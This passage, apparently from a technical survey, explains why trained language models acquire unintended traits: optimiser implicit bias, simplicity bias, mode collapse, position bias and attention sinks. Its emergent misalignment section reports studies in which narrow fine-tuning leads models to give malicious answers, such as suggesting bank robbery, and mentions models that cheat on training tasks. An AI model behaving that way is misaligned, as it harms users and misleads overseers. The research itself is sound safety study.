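The effect can undo safety training. When Razin and colleagues used DPO to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, as probability moved from the preferred refusals to harmful answers. The preferred answers were refusals, though someone who saw only the finished model might well have blamed the raters for preferring harmful ones. The main cause was pairs of answers that the network represented in similar ways, and removing them from the data greatly reduced the problem.

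### Lost diversity

Post-trained models also tend to give less varied answers than base models. A model asked five times for a joke about coffee may tell nearly the same joke each time. In *Verbalized Sampling* (2025), Zhang and colleagues trace this to the people who compare answers. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what is familiar, and Zhang and colleagues report the same tendency in preference data, where raters favour typical text. They call this typicality bias. If an answer's probability under the starting model stands in for its familiarity, the reward becomes

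$$R(y) = R_{\text{true}}(y) + a \log \pi_0(y)$$

where $a$ is the strength of the bias. Substituting this into the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty gives

$$\pi_b(y) \propto \pi_0(y)^{1 + a/b}\, e^{R_{\text{true}}(y)/b}$$

Suppose the starting model tells one of two equally good jokes 80% of the time and the other 20%. If $a = b$, the exponent is 2, so the odds go from 4:1 to 16:1 and the first joke's share rises to 94%. This explanation is adaptive because the reward favours the familiar joke.

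GX-Chen and colleagues (2025) blame the objective instead in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning Is Designed to Mode Collapse*. With the weak KL penalties developers often use, the best possible policy may concentrate on very few answers. If one joke scores 0.1 higher than another and the penalty weight $b$ is 0.01, the odds in its favour grow by a factor of $e^{10}$, about 22,000. This would happen even if raters had no preference for familiar answers and simply found one joke slightly funnier. Reversing the direction of the KL divergence doesn't reliably preserve variety, although many researchers expected it to.

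The two explanations are compatible, since both follow from the same formula, but they differ for answers with equal rewards. Without typicality bias, the objective keeps the odds between two such answers the same as in the starting model. A rare correct solution therefore stays rare relative to a common one, which is part of GX-Chen and colleagues' complaint, but it doesn't become rarer. If a program rather than human raters checks the answers, and one correct solution still displaces another with the same score, the more likely causes are chance and the loss of entropy that Chen and colleagues attribute to clipping.

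Some of the variety survives training. Zhang and colleagues asked models to write several answers at once and state a probability for each, which made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse without retraining. This doesn't show which cause reduced the diversity, because the prompt could work in either case. In training, correcting the raters' bias would leave the effect of small quality differences in place, while a stronger KL penalty would weaken both effects but also limit how much the model could improve.

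## Simplicity bias and implicit regularisation

Even an informative loss or reward does not determine which of several equally good solutions a model will learn. A model with only two weights can show how the solution it learns depends on the optimiser.

### Two weights and one example

A model that multiplies two input numbers by weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ and adds the results can fit a single training example perfectly in infinitely many ways. If the input is (1, 2) and the target is 5, any weights with $w_1 + 2w_2 = 5$ work.

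If the loss is the squared error, the gradient is

$$\nabla L = -2\,(5 - w_1 - 2w_2)\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}$$

The gradient always lies along (1, 2), so gradient descent from zero raises the second weight twice as fast as the first and stops at (1, 2). Sign-based descent uses only the sign of each weight's gradient, so it moves every weight by the same amount and reaches (5/3, 5/3) if its steps shrink enough for it to settle. Coordinate descent changes only the weight with the steepest gradient, which here is always the second, and reaches (0, 5/2).

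| Method, starting from zero | Weights reached | Euclidean norm | Largest weight | Sum of weights | Answer to (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (1, 2) | 2.24 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Sign-based descent | (1.67, 1.67) | 2.36 | 1.67 | 3.33 | 1.67 |
| Coordinate descent | (0, 2.5) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |

The Euclidean norm is $\sqrt{w_1^2 + w_2^2}$, the length of the weight vector. All three models have zero loss, but they give different outputs for the input (1, 0), and nothing in the training data shows which is right. The model that gradient descent finds also depends on the starting weights. Starting from (3, 0), it ends at (3.4, 0.8), and the resulting model outputs 3.4 for the same input.

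Developers often regularise a model by adding a penalty on large weights to the loss. Here the loss had no such penalty, but gradient descent starting from zero still found the solution with the smallest Euclidean norm. Implicit regularisation is the part of implicit bias that comes from the optimiser.

### Smallest norm and largest margin

The first result in the table holds for any linear model with more weights than examples. Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018) explain in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* that gradient descent converges to the perfect fit nearest its starting point. Every gradient is a combination of the training inputs, so the weights can move only in directions those inputs span. The step size and the choice of batches don't affect where training ends.

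Other optimisers are less predictable. In the example, sign-based descent found the solution whose largest weight was as small as possible, so it minimised the norm that matches its way of taking steps. Gunasekar and colleagues show that optimisers do not always do this for losses like the squared error. The end point can depend on the step size, and it can differ from the solution that minimises the matching norm even when the steps are infinitely small.

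Classification works differently because its usual loss never reaches zero. Suppose each training example has a label $y$ of +1 or −1, and the loss on it is $\log(1 + e^{-y\,w \cdot x})$. Once the model classifies every example correctly, it can still lower the loss by making all its weights larger, so the weights grow forever. Only their direction affects which class the model picks. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that under gradient descent this direction converges to the one with the largest margin, meaning the largest value of

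$$\frac{\min_i\, y_i\, w \cdot x_i}{\|w\|}$$

The margin is the distance from the boundary between the classes to the nearest training example. As the weights grow, each example's contribution to the gradient shrinks exponentially with its score. The examples nearest the boundary soon account for nearly all of the gradient, and training keeps pushing the boundary away from them.

This convergence is very slow. The loss falls roughly as $1/t$ after $t$ steps, but the distance to the largest-margin direction generally falls as $1/\log t$, so going from a thousand steps to a million only halves that distance. A classifier's outputs on new inputs can therefore keep changing long after it classifies every training example correctly.

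### The cost of finite steps

A further bias comes from the size of the steps. A ball rolling very slowly down a slope would follow a smooth path, whereas gradient descent goes straight ahead for a distance set by the step size $h$ and only then looks at the slope again. Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, calculated that these steps stay closer to the smooth path for a slightly different loss:

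$$\tilde{L}(\theta) = L(\theta) + \frac{h}{4}\,\|\nabla L(\theta)\|^2$$

Let $H$ be the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Following the smooth path for a time $h$ moves the weights by $-h\nabla L + \tfrac{h^2}{2}H\nabla L$, up to smaller terms, while a gradient step moves them by $-h\nabla L$. To match the step, a smooth path needs an additional velocity of $-\tfrac{h}{2}H\nabla L$, which is the negative gradient of the extra term, $\tfrac{h}{4}\|\nabla L\|^2$.

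Training therefore behaves as if the loss had an added penalty on steep regions. Barrett and Dherin illustrate this with a model that multiplies its input by two weights, $a$ and $b$. If the input is 1 and the target is 4, any pair with $ab = 4$ fits. The squared gradient is $(a^2 + b^2)(4 - ab)^2$, so for the same small error the penalty near (8, 0.5) is about eight times the penalty near (2, 2). In their experiments with this model, larger steps led to solutions with smaller weights.

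The penalty is zero wherever the gradient is zero, so every perfect fit remains a perfect fit. But the penalty changes the path that training takes, and therefore the solution it reaches. Because larger steps have other effects, the researchers ran a control in which they kept the steps small and added the penalty to the loss by hand. The test accuracy of an image classifier improved, which is good evidence that the penalty itself helps. The derivation assumes moderate steps and a gradient computed from all the data. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) has since tested its method for measuring such effects by trying to recover the known strength of this penalty from the steps that training takes.

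### Adam

Developers train most language models with Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step for each weight separately. It divides a running average of each weight's gradient by the gradient's typical recent size plus a constant $\epsilon$, usually $10^{-8}$, that prevents division by zero. When gradients are much larger than $\epsilon$, every weight moves by about the same amount, much as in sign-based descent.

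Zhang, Zou and Cao (2024), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data*, proved that a linear classifier trained by Adam without the stability constant $\epsilon$ converges to the largest margin, where the norm is the size of the largest weight. Gradient descent can produce a classifier that assigns the same input to a different class. If the only training example is (1, 2) with the label +1, gradient descent settles in the direction (1, 2) and Adam in the direction (1, 1). The input (3, −2) then scores −1 with gradient descent and +1 with Adam.

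Earlier work had found that Adam with a positive $\epsilon$ reaches the same solution as gradient descent, because the gradients eventually become small compared with $\epsilon$. *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (Fan and Szepesvári, 2026) reconciles the two results by calculating how long each phase lasts. If the step size shrinks as $1/\sqrt{t}$, Adam's updates start to resemble gradient descent after a number of steps proportional to $(\ln 1/\epsilon)^2$, which is about 340 for the usual $\epsilon$, times an unknown constant. Getting close to gradient descent's solution takes a number of steps that grows as a power of $1/\epsilon$, which could be enormous. A training run may well end while the classifier still has the margin typical of sign-based descent.

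*Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) constructs datasets on which Adam does reach gradient descent's solution when it processes one example at a time. *On the Implicit Bias of Adam* (Cattaneo, 2023) repeats Barrett and Dherin's analysis for Adam and finds that the extra term usually works against shrinking the gradient, measured by the sum of its components' absolute values. So a preference found in gradient descent may not carry over to the optimiser used to train most chatbots. The results about margins also concern linear models, and none of them predicts what a language model will do. They do suggest testing whether the trait changes when only the optimiser is changed.

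### Simple functions under random weights

Simplicity bias is a network's tendency to learn simple patterns, which can be simple functions or easily extracted features. Sometimes the network learns nothing else. Testing for the bias requires a measure of simplicity. Teney and colleagues use three in *Neural Redshift* (2024): how quickly the output fluctuates as the input changes, the order of the polynomial needed to describe the function, and how far a computer can compress a list of the function's outputs.

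A bias towards simplicity can exist before any training. Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) set the weights of a small network at random, again and again, and recorded which function it computed. With seven yes-or-no inputs there are 128 possible inputs and $2^{128}$ possible functions, so if all functions were equally likely, the same one would almost never come up twice. In fact some simple functions came up very often. The researchers explain this with an upper bound on the probability of a function $f$:

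$$P(f) \le 2^{-a K(f) + b}$$

Here $K(f)$ is the approximate length, in bits, of the shortest description of $f$. The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the network but not on $f$. If $a = 1$, a function that takes 20 more bits to describe has an upper bound about a million times lower.

The bound comes from coding theory. An efficient code gives short names to common items, and a function with probability $P(f)$ can have a name of about $\log_2 (1/P(f))$ bits. Anyone with a description of the network can work out the code and look up which function a name refers to. The shortest description of $f$ is therefore no longer than its name plus a description of the network, and rearranging this gives the bound with $a = 1$. So a complicated function can't be common unless the network is also complicated to describe. A simple function may still be rare, because the bound is only an upper limit on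 probability. Nobody can compute the length of the shortest description, so researchers estimate it with a compression program.

Evolution has a counterpart, which Schaper and Louis (2014) called the "arrival of the frequent". They studied RNA molecules, whose sequence determines the shape they fold into. Vast numbers of sequences fold into some shapes, and very few fold into others. A population can settle on a common shape even when a rarer one would be fitter, because mutation may never produce the rarer one. Selection explains why the shape beat the alternatives that appeared, and the map from sequences to shapes explains which alternatives appeared. In a neural network, the weights correspond to the sequence, and the function they compute corresponds to the shape.

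### Optimiser or architecture

If random weights already favour simple functions, the optimiser may contribute little to that preference. Mingard and colleagues (2020) tested this by taking functions that fit the training data and comparing how often stochastic gradient descent reached each one with how often random weights that fit the data would produce it. The two probabilities agreed closely. The researchers concluded that the map from weights to functions is the main reason why networks generalise well, and that the optimiser's settings make a smaller difference. The same group put this view in the title of a later paper, *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023).

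*Neural Redshift* also finds the bias in random networks, without any gradient descent, but argues that not all neural networks have it. The bias depends on common components such as ReLUs, units that pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. ReLU networks are biased towards simple functions whatever their depth or the size of their weights. With other units, the bias varies with the size of the weights, and Teney and colleagues could adjust or remove it. They used this to help networks learn complex functions such as arithmetic on remainders. Transformers, the design behind current language models, also produced simple sequences when their weights were random.

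The optimiser still matters. In the two-weight example, three methods trained the same model on the same data and reached different functions. Architecture probably accounts for most of the general preference for simple functions, but the optimiser can determine which of two fairly simple functions the model learns. Researchers can investigate how much each contributes to a particular trait by changing one and keeping the other fixed.

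### Easy features that crowd out better ones

In 2020, Shah and colleagues showed that simplicity bias can make a network ignore useful information. They trained image classifiers on pairs of pictures stacked like the halves of a domino, with a handwritten digit in one half and a photograph of an object in the other. Either half was enough to work out the class, but the networks relied on the digit alone. When the researchers scrambled the digits, accuracy fell to about chance, even though the photographs still showed the class.

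Hermann and Lampinen found that a network given two equally useful features tends to rely on the one that was easier to decode from its internal activity before training. Sometimes an easy feature that was only weakly related to the answer suppressed a harder one that predicted it better. This measure of ease is useful because it can be computed before training.

Later work found that this depends partly on the optimiser. *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used artificial data with two classes. One class formed a single cluster on the left, and the other formed two clusters on the right, one above the other. Horizontal position is nearly enough to separate the classes, but the best boundary bends around the left cluster. Gradient descent learned a straight boundary based only on horizontal position, while Adam learned a bent boundary that used both coordinates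 and made fewer mistakes. The researchers proved this for a small network with unlimited data, using a simplified Adam without running averages, which is the same as sign-based descent.

They also compared Adam with stochastic gradient descent on realistic datasets that contain misleading shortcuts, including the domino pictures. Adam did better on the groups of examples where the shortcut fails. The 2020 results are therefore partly findings about stochastic gradient descent, and applying them directly to language models trained with Adam would be a mistake. A preference for easy features also makes it hard to predict which goal a model will learn from confounded data, where an easy goal and the intended one earn the same score.

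### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is the most worrying case of training selecting an unexpected solution. Training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave on unrelated ones. Betley and colleagues (2025) discovered it when they fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chatbot model, on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20% of its answers to eight selected questions were malicious, as were 6% of its answers to 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance.

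The most informative experiment was a control in which the user asked for the same insecure code for a security course. Models trained on these examples showed little of the broad misbehaviour. The code was the same, so neither the code itself nor fine-tuning in general can explain the original result. The two datasets differed in the implied intention of whoever was answering.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) found the same effect with bad advice. The researchers wrote 6,000 questions in each of eight domains, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on either correct or incorrect answers. Incorrect answers caused broad misbehaviour whichever domain they came from, while correct ones did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car-maintenance advice suggested robbing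 a bank. A version of GPT-4o without safety training was affected about as much as the ordinary one, so the effect doesn't require the loss of earlier safety training.

Other data suggest that fine-tuning itself can cause some of the misalignment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained models on human answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. Answers that readers had voted down caused more misalignment, but even the top-voted answers caused some. To estimate the effect of bad examples fairly, researchers therefore have to subtract the effect of good examples on the same topic.

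In the insecure-code experiment, writing insecure code lowered the training loss, so it is an adaptation to that loss. The loss never measured answers to questions about money or politics, so misbehaviour on those questions is a byproduct of the fine-tuning. The same holds when the training signal is a reward. Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning on o3-mini, a reasoning model, with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers in one domain, and the model began to misbehave in others too. Similar behaviour has appeared in models that learned to cheat on their training tasks. Wang and colleagues note that a reward carries far less information than a set of written answers. If such a weak signal is enough, the broad behaviour must be easy for the model to learn.

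### Why the broad solution can be easier

A model could in principle learn to give bad medical advice and behave normally otherwise. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) compared this narrow solution with the general one, in which the model also behaves badly in other areas. They found that the general solution reached a lower loss for the same size of change to the weights. It was also more stable, in that small random changes to the weights worsened its fit less.

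The two-weight model shows how the first of these could produce emergent misalignment. Suppose $w_1$ makes only medical answers more harmful, $w_2$ makes all answers more harmful, and a medical answer is twice as sensitive to $w_2$ as to $w_1$. Fine-tuning has to raise the harmfulness of medical answers by 5. Gradient descent from zero ends at (1, 2), where $w_2$ provides 4 of the 5 units, so answers on other topics become more harmful by up to 4. The narrow solution (5, 0) fits the data just as well, but its norm is 5, compared with 2.24 for (1, 2).

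These results depend on the sensitivities. If medical answers were twice as sensitive to the medical weight as to the general weight, gradient descent would end at (2, 1) and the general weight would provide only 1 of the 5 units. Some of the effect would still spread, because gradient descent changes every weight that helps. Only measurements can show whether broad misbehaviour takes a smaller weight change than narrow misbehaviour in a real network.

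*Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, by Soligo, Turner and colleagues, provides some indirect evidence that the change is small. They produced emergent misalignment in a model with 14 billion parameters by training very small additions to the weights, called adapters, in just nine of its layers. Zhang and colleagues looked for a better-behaved solution by fine-tuning a model on risky financial advice with five kinds of schedule for changing the step size during a run. They found no run with clearly better behaviour at a similar or lower loss. Training evidently does not find the narrow solution by accident, though the search was limited and the researchers accept that all the runs may have ended in the same place.

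### Personas and other explanations

Another explanation is that the model takes on a character it learned from human writing. On this view, someone who gives insecure code to an unsuspecting user is probably malicious in other ways too, and fine-tuning makes the model write as such a person would. This accounts for the security-course control, since a helpful teacher could have written the same code.

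Wang and colleagues looked for such characters inside GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into many separate features. Out of 2.1 million features, they selected ten that strongly controlled misalignment. Strengthening the most effective one, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, made the original model misbehave, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. When they searched a million web documents for text that activated these features, they repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

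These studies examined models after fine-tuning had changed them, or used the changes to choose which features to study. Nadaf instead identified a persona before any fine-tuning, by comparing a model's internal activity on the same answer when its instructions described the speaker as reckless versus cautious. Throughout fine-tuning, Nadaf blocked the directions that distinguished the two, which reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Blocking the same number of random directions had no effect. But blocking the persona directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow task, so the experiment doesn't show that they cause the behaviour to spread beyond that task. The model also didn't reproduce the security-course result. It gave misaligned answers in 1.8% to 5.2% of cases after training on insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the version for education.

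In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) reject the persona explanation. They used the original model's internal activity to measure how similar each of 822 test prompts was to the fine-tuning prompts. After fine-tuning, models gave more harmful answers to the more similar prompts, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Instructing a model to act as an evil character produced no such pattern. Changing only the format of the training data, such as turning medical advice into code, roughly halved the misalignment.

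They also found that models misaligned by different data don't always change in the same way. In one model, the internal directions that distinguished misaligned answers were very similar after training on medical and financial advice (cosine similarity 0.77), but unrelated after training on medical advice and insecure code (−0.04). These results don't fit the idea that every bad dataset switches on a single evil character, but they might fit a weaker version of the persona explanation, in which prompts that resemble the training data evoke the character more strongly.

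A persona can also be part of the simplicity explanation. The persona is a proposal about what the model learned, and simplicity could explain why training led to it rather than to a narrow alternative. If the network already represents a malicious speaker, strengthening that representation may be the smallest change that fits the data. In the two-weight example, the persona would explain why answers are so sensitive to the general weight.

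The size of the effect is uncertain, whichever explanation is right. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that seemingly minor properties of the training data changed the results considerably. A few good examples seemed to cure its misaligned models almost immediately, but most of the apparent improvement was an effect of answer length. That casts some doubt on similar findings, including the OpenAI study's report that 200 good examples completely restored a model. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that scores for the same answers vary substantially with the judge and the threshold, and that the scores don't distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability.

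### Measuring simplicity in advance

The main objection to explanations based on simplicity is that they can fit any result. If the model had learned to write insecure code and nothing else, someone could have said that changing one habit is simpler than changing a whole character. The two-weight example has the same problem, since each of the three solutions is the smallest by one of the three measures in the table. Turner, Soligo and colleagues also report, in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, that experts surveyed before the discovery became public found emergent misalignment highly unexpected.

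To meet this objection, researchers have to choose the measure and calculate it before they know the outcome. Weight norm and stability are a good start because they don't depend on how a person would describe the behaviour. But Soligo, Turner and colleagues used them to explain a result that was already known, which is weaker evidence than a successful prediction.

Two early studies try to predict misbehaviour from the model before fine-tuning. Li and colleagues measured their distances in that model, but they reported the layer that gave the best correlation and averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts at a time, both of which make the relationship look stronger than it would for a single prompt. Zhang and colleagues used the model's internal activity to predict how harmful its answers to individual prompts would be after fine-tuning, and explained between 20% and 50% of the variation. Both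 studies predict where misbehaviour will appear once a dataset is known to cause it, but not whether training will produce the broad solution.

Nadaf comes closer by calculating the effect of the first step of fine-tuning. This step favoured misaligned answers slightly more for insecure code than for the same code in an educational setting. Its effect on each group of prompts correlated at 0.77 to 0.80 with the later change, but it mostly predicted how easily the answers to those prompts would shift under either kind of training. The first step on ordinary, harmless conversations favoured misaligned answers even more strongly, so this measure would have given a false alarm.

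A stronger test would start with a new dataset whose effects nobody knows. Researchers could add penalties to push one model towards a narrow solution and another towards a broad one, measure the norm and stability of both, and publish a prediction before running ordinary fine-tuning. If training regularly ended at the solution that was less simple by these measures, the explanation would be wrong, at least for those measures.

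## Traits imposed by the architecture

An untrained network already tends to compute simple functions, and its architecture can also give it more specific traits. A transformer's architecture determines how information can move from one part of a text to another. Training adjusts only the weights, so it can't change these rules. Researchers have linked the rules to three traits: neglecting the middle of long inputs, attending heavily to the first token, and miscounting letters.

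### What the design fixes in advance

A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token's position in the text and updates these lists in a series of layers. Within a layer, attention heads carry information between positions. For position $i$, a head computes a score $s_{ij}$ for each position $j$ and converts the scores into weights with the softmax function:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \le i} e^{s_{ik}}}$$

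The head's output at position $i$ is an average of information from position $i$ and earlier positions, weighted by $a_{ij}$. The weights always sum to one, so a head can't give every position zero weight. The sum stops at $i$ because the causal mask blocks later positions. Without the mask, a model learning to predict the next token could copy that token from the input.

Most transformers also have a position encoding, which makes the attention scores depend on where tokens are. ALiBi, for example, lowers each score in proportion to the distance between the two tokens. The more common RoPE rotates the vectors used to compute the scores by an angle that depends on position. Finally, residual connections add each layer's output to its input instead of replacing it.

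### Neglect of the middle

In 2023, Nelson Liu and colleagues gave language models a question and several documents, one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 and Claude did well when the document was near the beginning or end and much worse when it was in the middle. Researchers call this U-shaped pattern in accuracy "lost in the middle".

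*GPT-5 vs Other LLMs in Long Short-Context Performance* (2026) tested GPT-5, Grok-4, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4, and concluded that newer generations had largely overcome the problem. But in a task about detecting depression, accuracy still fell to between 50% and 53% when the input exceeded about 70,000 tokens. *SCOUT* (2026) likewise reports that recent models are nearly perfect at finding one planted sentence in a long text, but cites tests in which accuracy drops sharply beyond 100,000 tokens if the key information is only implicit. Failing on long inputs and neglecting their middle are separate faults, and a model can have either one alone.

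Both papers discuss models from 2025, so the effect may be smaller still in the newest ones. Researchers are still looking for remedies. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) proposes changing the position encoding while the model is running, without retraining.

### Why early tokens have more influence

A model predicts the next token from the final position, and information can reach that position by many routes. Take three tokens and two layers. Token 1 can pass information to the third position in the first layer or in the second, or it can go through the second position on the way. That makes three routes. Token 2 has two routes and token 3 has one. With $n$ tokens and $H$ layers, the number of routes from token $j$ to the final position is

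$$\binom{n-j+H-1}{H-1}$$

With ten tokens and four layers, there are 220 routes from the first token, 56 from the fifth and one from the last. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) notes that the mask seemed fairly unimportant, and that for a long time few researchers examined how it affects the flow of information.

The routes also differ in weight. Suppose every head spreads its attention evenly over the positions it can see. After one layer, the first position contains only token 1, the second is half token 1, and the third is one-third token 1. In the next layer, the third position averages all three, so token 1's share is

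$$\frac{1}{3}\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3}\right) = \frac{11}{18}$$

or about 61%. Token 2 has 28% and token 3 has 11%. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, prove that under mild conditions the first token's share approaches 100% as layers are added, even when attention is uneven.

Real models have dozens of layers and don't behave like this. The proof covers attention alone, and residual connections change the result. If each layer in the example keeps half of what a position already contains and takes the other half from attention, the three shares become 32%, 24% and 44%. The middle token now has the least influence, because the mask favours the beginning and the residual connections favour the end.

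*A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation on ten pretrained models by comparing each input token's measured effect on the model's prediction with calculations like the one above. Including residual connections at their measured strength reduced the average error from 0.62 to 0.09, on a scale where 1 means putting all the influence at the wrong end of the text. For the models with ALiBi, the calculation did not use the content of the text. The researchers also strengthened or weakened attention relative to the residual connections in six models, and the influence of early and late tokens shifted in the predicted direction in all 24 comparisons.

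### The U-shape before training

Herasimchyk and colleagues measured the strength of the residual connections in trained models, so training may have helped to produce the U. Chowdhury avoided this problem by examining networks with random weights. Their attention scores are all close to zero, so softmax produces nearly equal weights, as in the three-token example. RoPE makes no difference at this stage, because rotating a random vector produces another random vector.

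Chowdhury measured how much a small change at each position in a 2,048-token input affected the internal state of a 24-layer Qwen2 network at the last position. Before any training, the influence was high near the beginning and end of the input and low in the middle, with or without RoPE. Untrained GPT-2 networks had the same pattern. In the untrained Qwen2 network, the greatest influence was about 100 times the smallest. Ordinary pretraining raised this ratio to about 1,000.

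Chowdhury's term for the middle, "factorial dead zone", overstates the effect. With attention alone, influence in the middle would shrink in proportion to $1/(H-1)!$, or about $10^{-22}$ for 24 layers. The measured ratio of 100 implies that routes combining attention and residual connections restore most of that lost influence.

These measurements also concern influence, not accuracy. An untrained network can't answer questions. In a trained one, attention depends on content, so a token in the middle can have little influence on average and still determine the answer when the question is about it. Both papers leave open how influence relates to accuracy.

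### The case that training teaches it

Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025) argue in *Lost in the Middle* that models neglect the middle of their input because of what their training tasks require. They trained two sizes of GPT-2 and a small Llama model from scratch on lists of 64 random nouns. Models trained to repeat the whole list in any order recalled nearly all of it but tended to start with the first words. Models trained to repeat only the last one to seven words remembered words near the end best. When trained on both tasks, the GPT-2 models recalled the beginning and end better than the middle. The Llama model still recalled nearly everything, though it now tended to start from either end.

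Salvatore and colleagues call the U-shape an optimal adaptation to these demands. That fits the advantage for late words, which the combined task required more often, but it fits the poor recall of middle words less well, because the task required those too and forgetting them raised the loss. The poor recall looks more like a result of limited capacity, which would also explain why the larger Llama model didn't show it.

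The demands alone don't explain the preference for early words either, since the whole-list task required every word equally. The researchers attribute this preference partly to architecture. T5, a transformer whose encoder reads the list in both directions, started its recall from anywhere in the list. A recurrent network, an older design that reads one item at a time, favoured the beginning. Recurrent networks have no causal attention mask, so reading in one direction may be enough to favour early items, whatever the mechanism.

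An experiment by Wu and colleagues also suggests that, in small networks, the architecture alone can favour the beginning, while the advantage at the end depends on the training data. They trained the networks to find a matching item among eight. When the match was equally likely to be anywhere, the networks favoured early positions, and deeper networks did so more strongly. The U appeared only when the training data put the match at the first or last position and the network had a position encoding.

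### Varying the data and the architecture

To settle the dispute, researchers would have to vary the training data and the architecture separately and measure accuracy at every position. Yu, Han and Park (2026), in *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, came close to this with dense retrievers, search models that represent queries and documents as lists of numbers and look for the closest match. Retrievers tend to miss information that comes late in a document. The researchers fine-tuned each of eight pretrained models of different designs, some with a causal mask and some without, in four ways, with the relevant passage always at the beginning, always in the middle, always at the end, or equally often in each position.

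All eight models came to favour the positions they had trained on. When the answer was near the start of a passage, a Qwen model scored 0.672 after training on answers at the beginning and 0.415 after training on answers at the end. For answers far into the passage, the scores were 0.407 and 0.702, respectively. Balanced training reduced the relative gap between the best and worst positions by 56% to 87%, compared with the most biased version of the same model. Some models kept traces of their earlier bias, but the fine-tuning data mostly determined its direction.

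This is strong evidence that data can override an architectural preference, but weaker evidence about where chatbots' neglect of the middle came from, because the researchers fine-tuned models that had already finished pretraining. The documents were also at most about 8,000 characters long, far shorter than the inputs that chatbots struggle with.

A similar experiment on language models would train several from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text where useful information is equally common at every distance. Each group would include models with stronger and weaker residual connections. If accuracy still dipped in the middle after balanced training, and the dip changed with the residual connections, the architecture would be responsible. If balanced training removed the dip, the ordinary data would be at least partly responsible, although the architecture might still have made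 the middle harder to learn.

### Attention to the first token

In many attention heads, most of the weight goes to the first token of the text, even when that token means very little. Researchers call this an attention sink. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) gives the usual explanation, that softmax makes a head distribute all its attention even when nothing relevant is available.

Suppose an attention head links verbs to their subjects, and the current word isn't a verb. If all 1,000 visible tokens score zero, each gets a weight of 0.1%, and the head adds an average of the whole text. If the first token scores 10 instead, it gets about 96% of the weight. As long as that token contributes little information, the head adds almost nothing. The first token is convenient because every position can attend to it.

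Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, tested the explanation by replacing softmax with a sigmoid, whose weights don't have to sum to one. In billion-parameter models, their measure of how many heads had a sink fell from 45.11% to 2.46%. When they made the sigmoid weights sum to one, sinks came back. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) reports the same contrast in a toy task where a model has to act only at a trigger token. At all other tokens, the softmax model put nearly all its attention on the first token, while a model using ReLU, which can set weights to zero, solved the task without a sink.

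The causal mask seems to affect where an attention sink forms. Wu and colleagues cite a finding by Gu and colleagues that when every token can attend to a whole opening passage, sinks form on all the tokens of that passage. But BERT and image transformers have sinks too, and they have no causal mask, so the mask can't be what makes sinks necessary.

In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025), researchers on Alibaba's Qwen team removed sinks another way, by multiplying each head's output by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the current token. *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026), which uses the same method, points out that the gate leaves the mask and softmax unchanged. The weights still sum to one, but a head with nothing to add can set its gate near zero. The share of attention going to the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%,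 according to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026). When all heads shared one gate score, the share fell only to 30.1%. So softmax creates a need for sinks only when heads have no other way to turn off their output.

### A useful sink

In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue that attention sinks are useful. Each layer of attention mixes information from different tokens, and too much mixing makes the tokens hard to tell apart. A head that attends mainly to the first token does less mixing.

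Salvatore and colleagues found some evidence that attention sinks serve a function. When they disrupted the attention layers that contained sinks, their models became worse at recalling whole lists, and the GPT-2 models lost the U-shape in the combined task, but recall of the last few words hardly changed. Disabling a whole layer is a crude test because it also removes whatever else the layer does. But disrupting attention to other positions did only local damage, which makes the first token's role more credible.

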